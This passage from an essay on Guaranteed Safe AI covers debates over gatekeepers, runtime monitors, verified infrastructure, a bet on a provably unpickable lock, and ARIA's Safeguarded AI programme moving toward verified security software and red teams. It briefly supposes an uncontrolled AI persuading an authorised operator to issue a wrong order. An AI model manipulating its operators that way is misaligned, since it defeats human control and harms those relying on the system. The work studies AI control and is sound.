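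Ammann's second reply is that verified infrastructure reduces the danger from AI that no gatekeeper controls. A proof like seL4's holds even against an attacker more capable than any its designers imagined. She also argues that proofs favour the defender, whereas an AI that finds bugs helps attackers and defenders equally. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that better software security would be great but says it is "not really an AI safety agenda", though he allows that it can be part of one. Other commenters argued that it should count because a company's own precautions with its most capable model no longer protect anyone if a hostile state can steal that model.

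This reply relies on modelling the uncontrolled AI's targets rather than its behaviour. It works best where the target is a machine. Even a verified computer will carry out a wrong order if an AI has persuaded an authorised operator to give it.

### Is a monitor an admission?

Hatfield-Dodds calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but one that "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The objection is fair if "guarantee" means a promise about the real world. But GS AI offers a theorem about a model, and the monitor tests whether that model still fits the real world.

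Some rough arithmetic shows how much the monitor contributes. Let δ be the highest probability of harm according to the proof, *w* the probability that the model is wrong, and *m* the probability that, if it is wrong, the monitor and backup fail to prevent harm. Then

*P*(harm) ≤ δ + *w* · *m*

Suppose δ is one in a million, *w* is 5% and *m* is 10%. The total is about 0.5%, nearly all of it from the second term. Without a monitor, it could be 5%. Proving a stronger theorem, with δ at one in a billion, would barely change the total, but a better monitor or model would lower it substantially.

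The same arithmetic supports Hatfield-Dodds's objection to the name "guaranteed safe". A figure of 0.5% that depends on somebody's estimates of *w* and *m* is an ordinary engineering judgement, even though a theorem is used to calculate it. One commenter who works on GS AI also concluded that the name is a misnomer, because he regards GS AI as one layer of "Swiss cheese", meaning several imperfect defences whose holes are unlikely to line up.

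### A bet about a lock

In 2024 Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet against one of the projects that Goldhaber and Omohundro had listed as useful, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. He called this "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and predicted that nobody would try it or that the attempt would fail. Omohundro declined, saying that he thought such projects should happen but was not predicting that they would. A co-author of the GS AI paper accepted and put up $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

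The co-author can win only if, by the end of 2026, somebody has produced a formally verified design for a lock that cannot be picked mechanically, and at least three locks built to it. The design must be public and allow at least a thousand different keys. Experts then have until the end of 2027 to pick the lock. Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds and loses if credible attempts fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, both give half their stakes to charity. They chose an arbiter from LessWrong, the forum that hosted the discussion.

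The specification is harder to write than it looks. For example, other readers asked whether a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and electronically adjustable cuts would count as a pick. Omohundro suggested a design that makes this question less important by separating the part that reads the key from the part that checks it. Nothing an attacker can touch through the keyhole would then contain information about the right key. Lockpickers exploit the fact that present-day locks do both jobs in one place.

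At these stakes, the co-author breaks even with a one in eleven (about 9%) chance of winning. He later wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant physical project to start within six months and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI might speed things up. By early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, nobody appeared to have announced such a lock.

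If Hatfield-Dodds wins, it will be because nobody built the lock, which is weaker evidence than a failed attempt. It would still count against the more confident claims that proofs about the physical world would come soon, since proponents have had more than two years to produce this one. A lock is small, its physics is well understood, and the only thing that must be modelled about people is a limit on the tools they bring.

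### What ARIA chose to work on

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the largest test of where the approach can work. It set out to demonstrate a gatekeeper in "at least one narrow domain" and looked for partners in energy, transport, telecommunications, healthcare and supply chains. Engineers already keep models in all of these fields, and none depends mainly on changing people's minds.

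ARIA (2024) set aside £5.4 million for ten teams in the first phase of applications and planned a second phase of £8.4 million about a year later. Nine teams started work, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). In one project, Lindus Health, a company that runs clinical trials, partnered with Nobuko Yoshida's computer science group at Oxford to develop reliable AI for designing trials (Lindus Health, 2025).

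SAILS, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, has the best-documented result. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of the processes and identified the most promising uses. The team is now building and testing products with industrial partners. This is useful groundwork, but it has not yet produced a guarantee for a running system.

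The second phase never opened. ARIA cancelled its competition for specialised AI in late 2025, and in 2026 it dropped the planned call for further physical applications but let the existing projects finish. On the programme's page, Ammann's team says the applications were meant to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that is much less risky than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan assumed that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, an assumption the team now considers false. Ammann's thesis adds that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely. Both reasons concern conditions outside the gatekeeper, which restrains only the copies of an AI that run behind it.

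Speed also mattered. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, Dalrymple said the programme had to make a difference sooner because AI might change society sooner than he had expected. He also said that projects in information technology get feedback much faster. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, waterworks and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them.

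In May 2026 ARIA invited proposals for verified security software and for a "red team" to attack it. By October, Ammann's team had funded eight projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Applications are now open on a rolling basis. Teams work in eight-week cycles and must state the threats and assumptions behind each proof. Hatfield-Dodds had asked for explicit threat modelling in place of world models, and in security the two are nearly the same.

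ARIA gave the pace of AI and the urgency of cyberattacks as its reasons, and the May thesis still names the physical domains as later targets, so none of these decisions is an admission that grids or supply chains cannot be modelled. The table condenses the examples in the May thesis's appendix, which are grouped under seven headings. The last column applies the test from the earlier sections by listing what a model would have to assume about people.

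| Domains in the 2026 thesis | Examples | What a model must assume about people |
|---|---|---|
| Software, hardware and data | Operating-system kernels, cryptography, processors, health records | Little or nothing for the code itself |
| Control of machines | Medical devices, aircraft, waterworks, robots among people | Limits on what users and bystanders do |
| Operational planning | Energy dispatch, transport, supply chains, hospital triage | That demand averages out or has a limit |
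| Scientific modelling | Epidemics, climate, clinical trials | Often how people respond to events and to the forecast |

The thesis's goal for the scientific models is consistency rather than correctness. The appendix does not mention persuasion, conversation, elections or government. Because the list is illustrative, their absence doesn't prove that anyone at ARIA considers them impossible, but it fits Ammann's exclusion of chatbots and of problems that depend on particular individuals.

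The cybersecurity projects will show how far AI can extend proofs about software, which was already the easiest domain to model, but they will provide little evidence about grids or hospitals. Ammann lists as an open question whether to fund another round of applications in 2027, when the programme is due to end.
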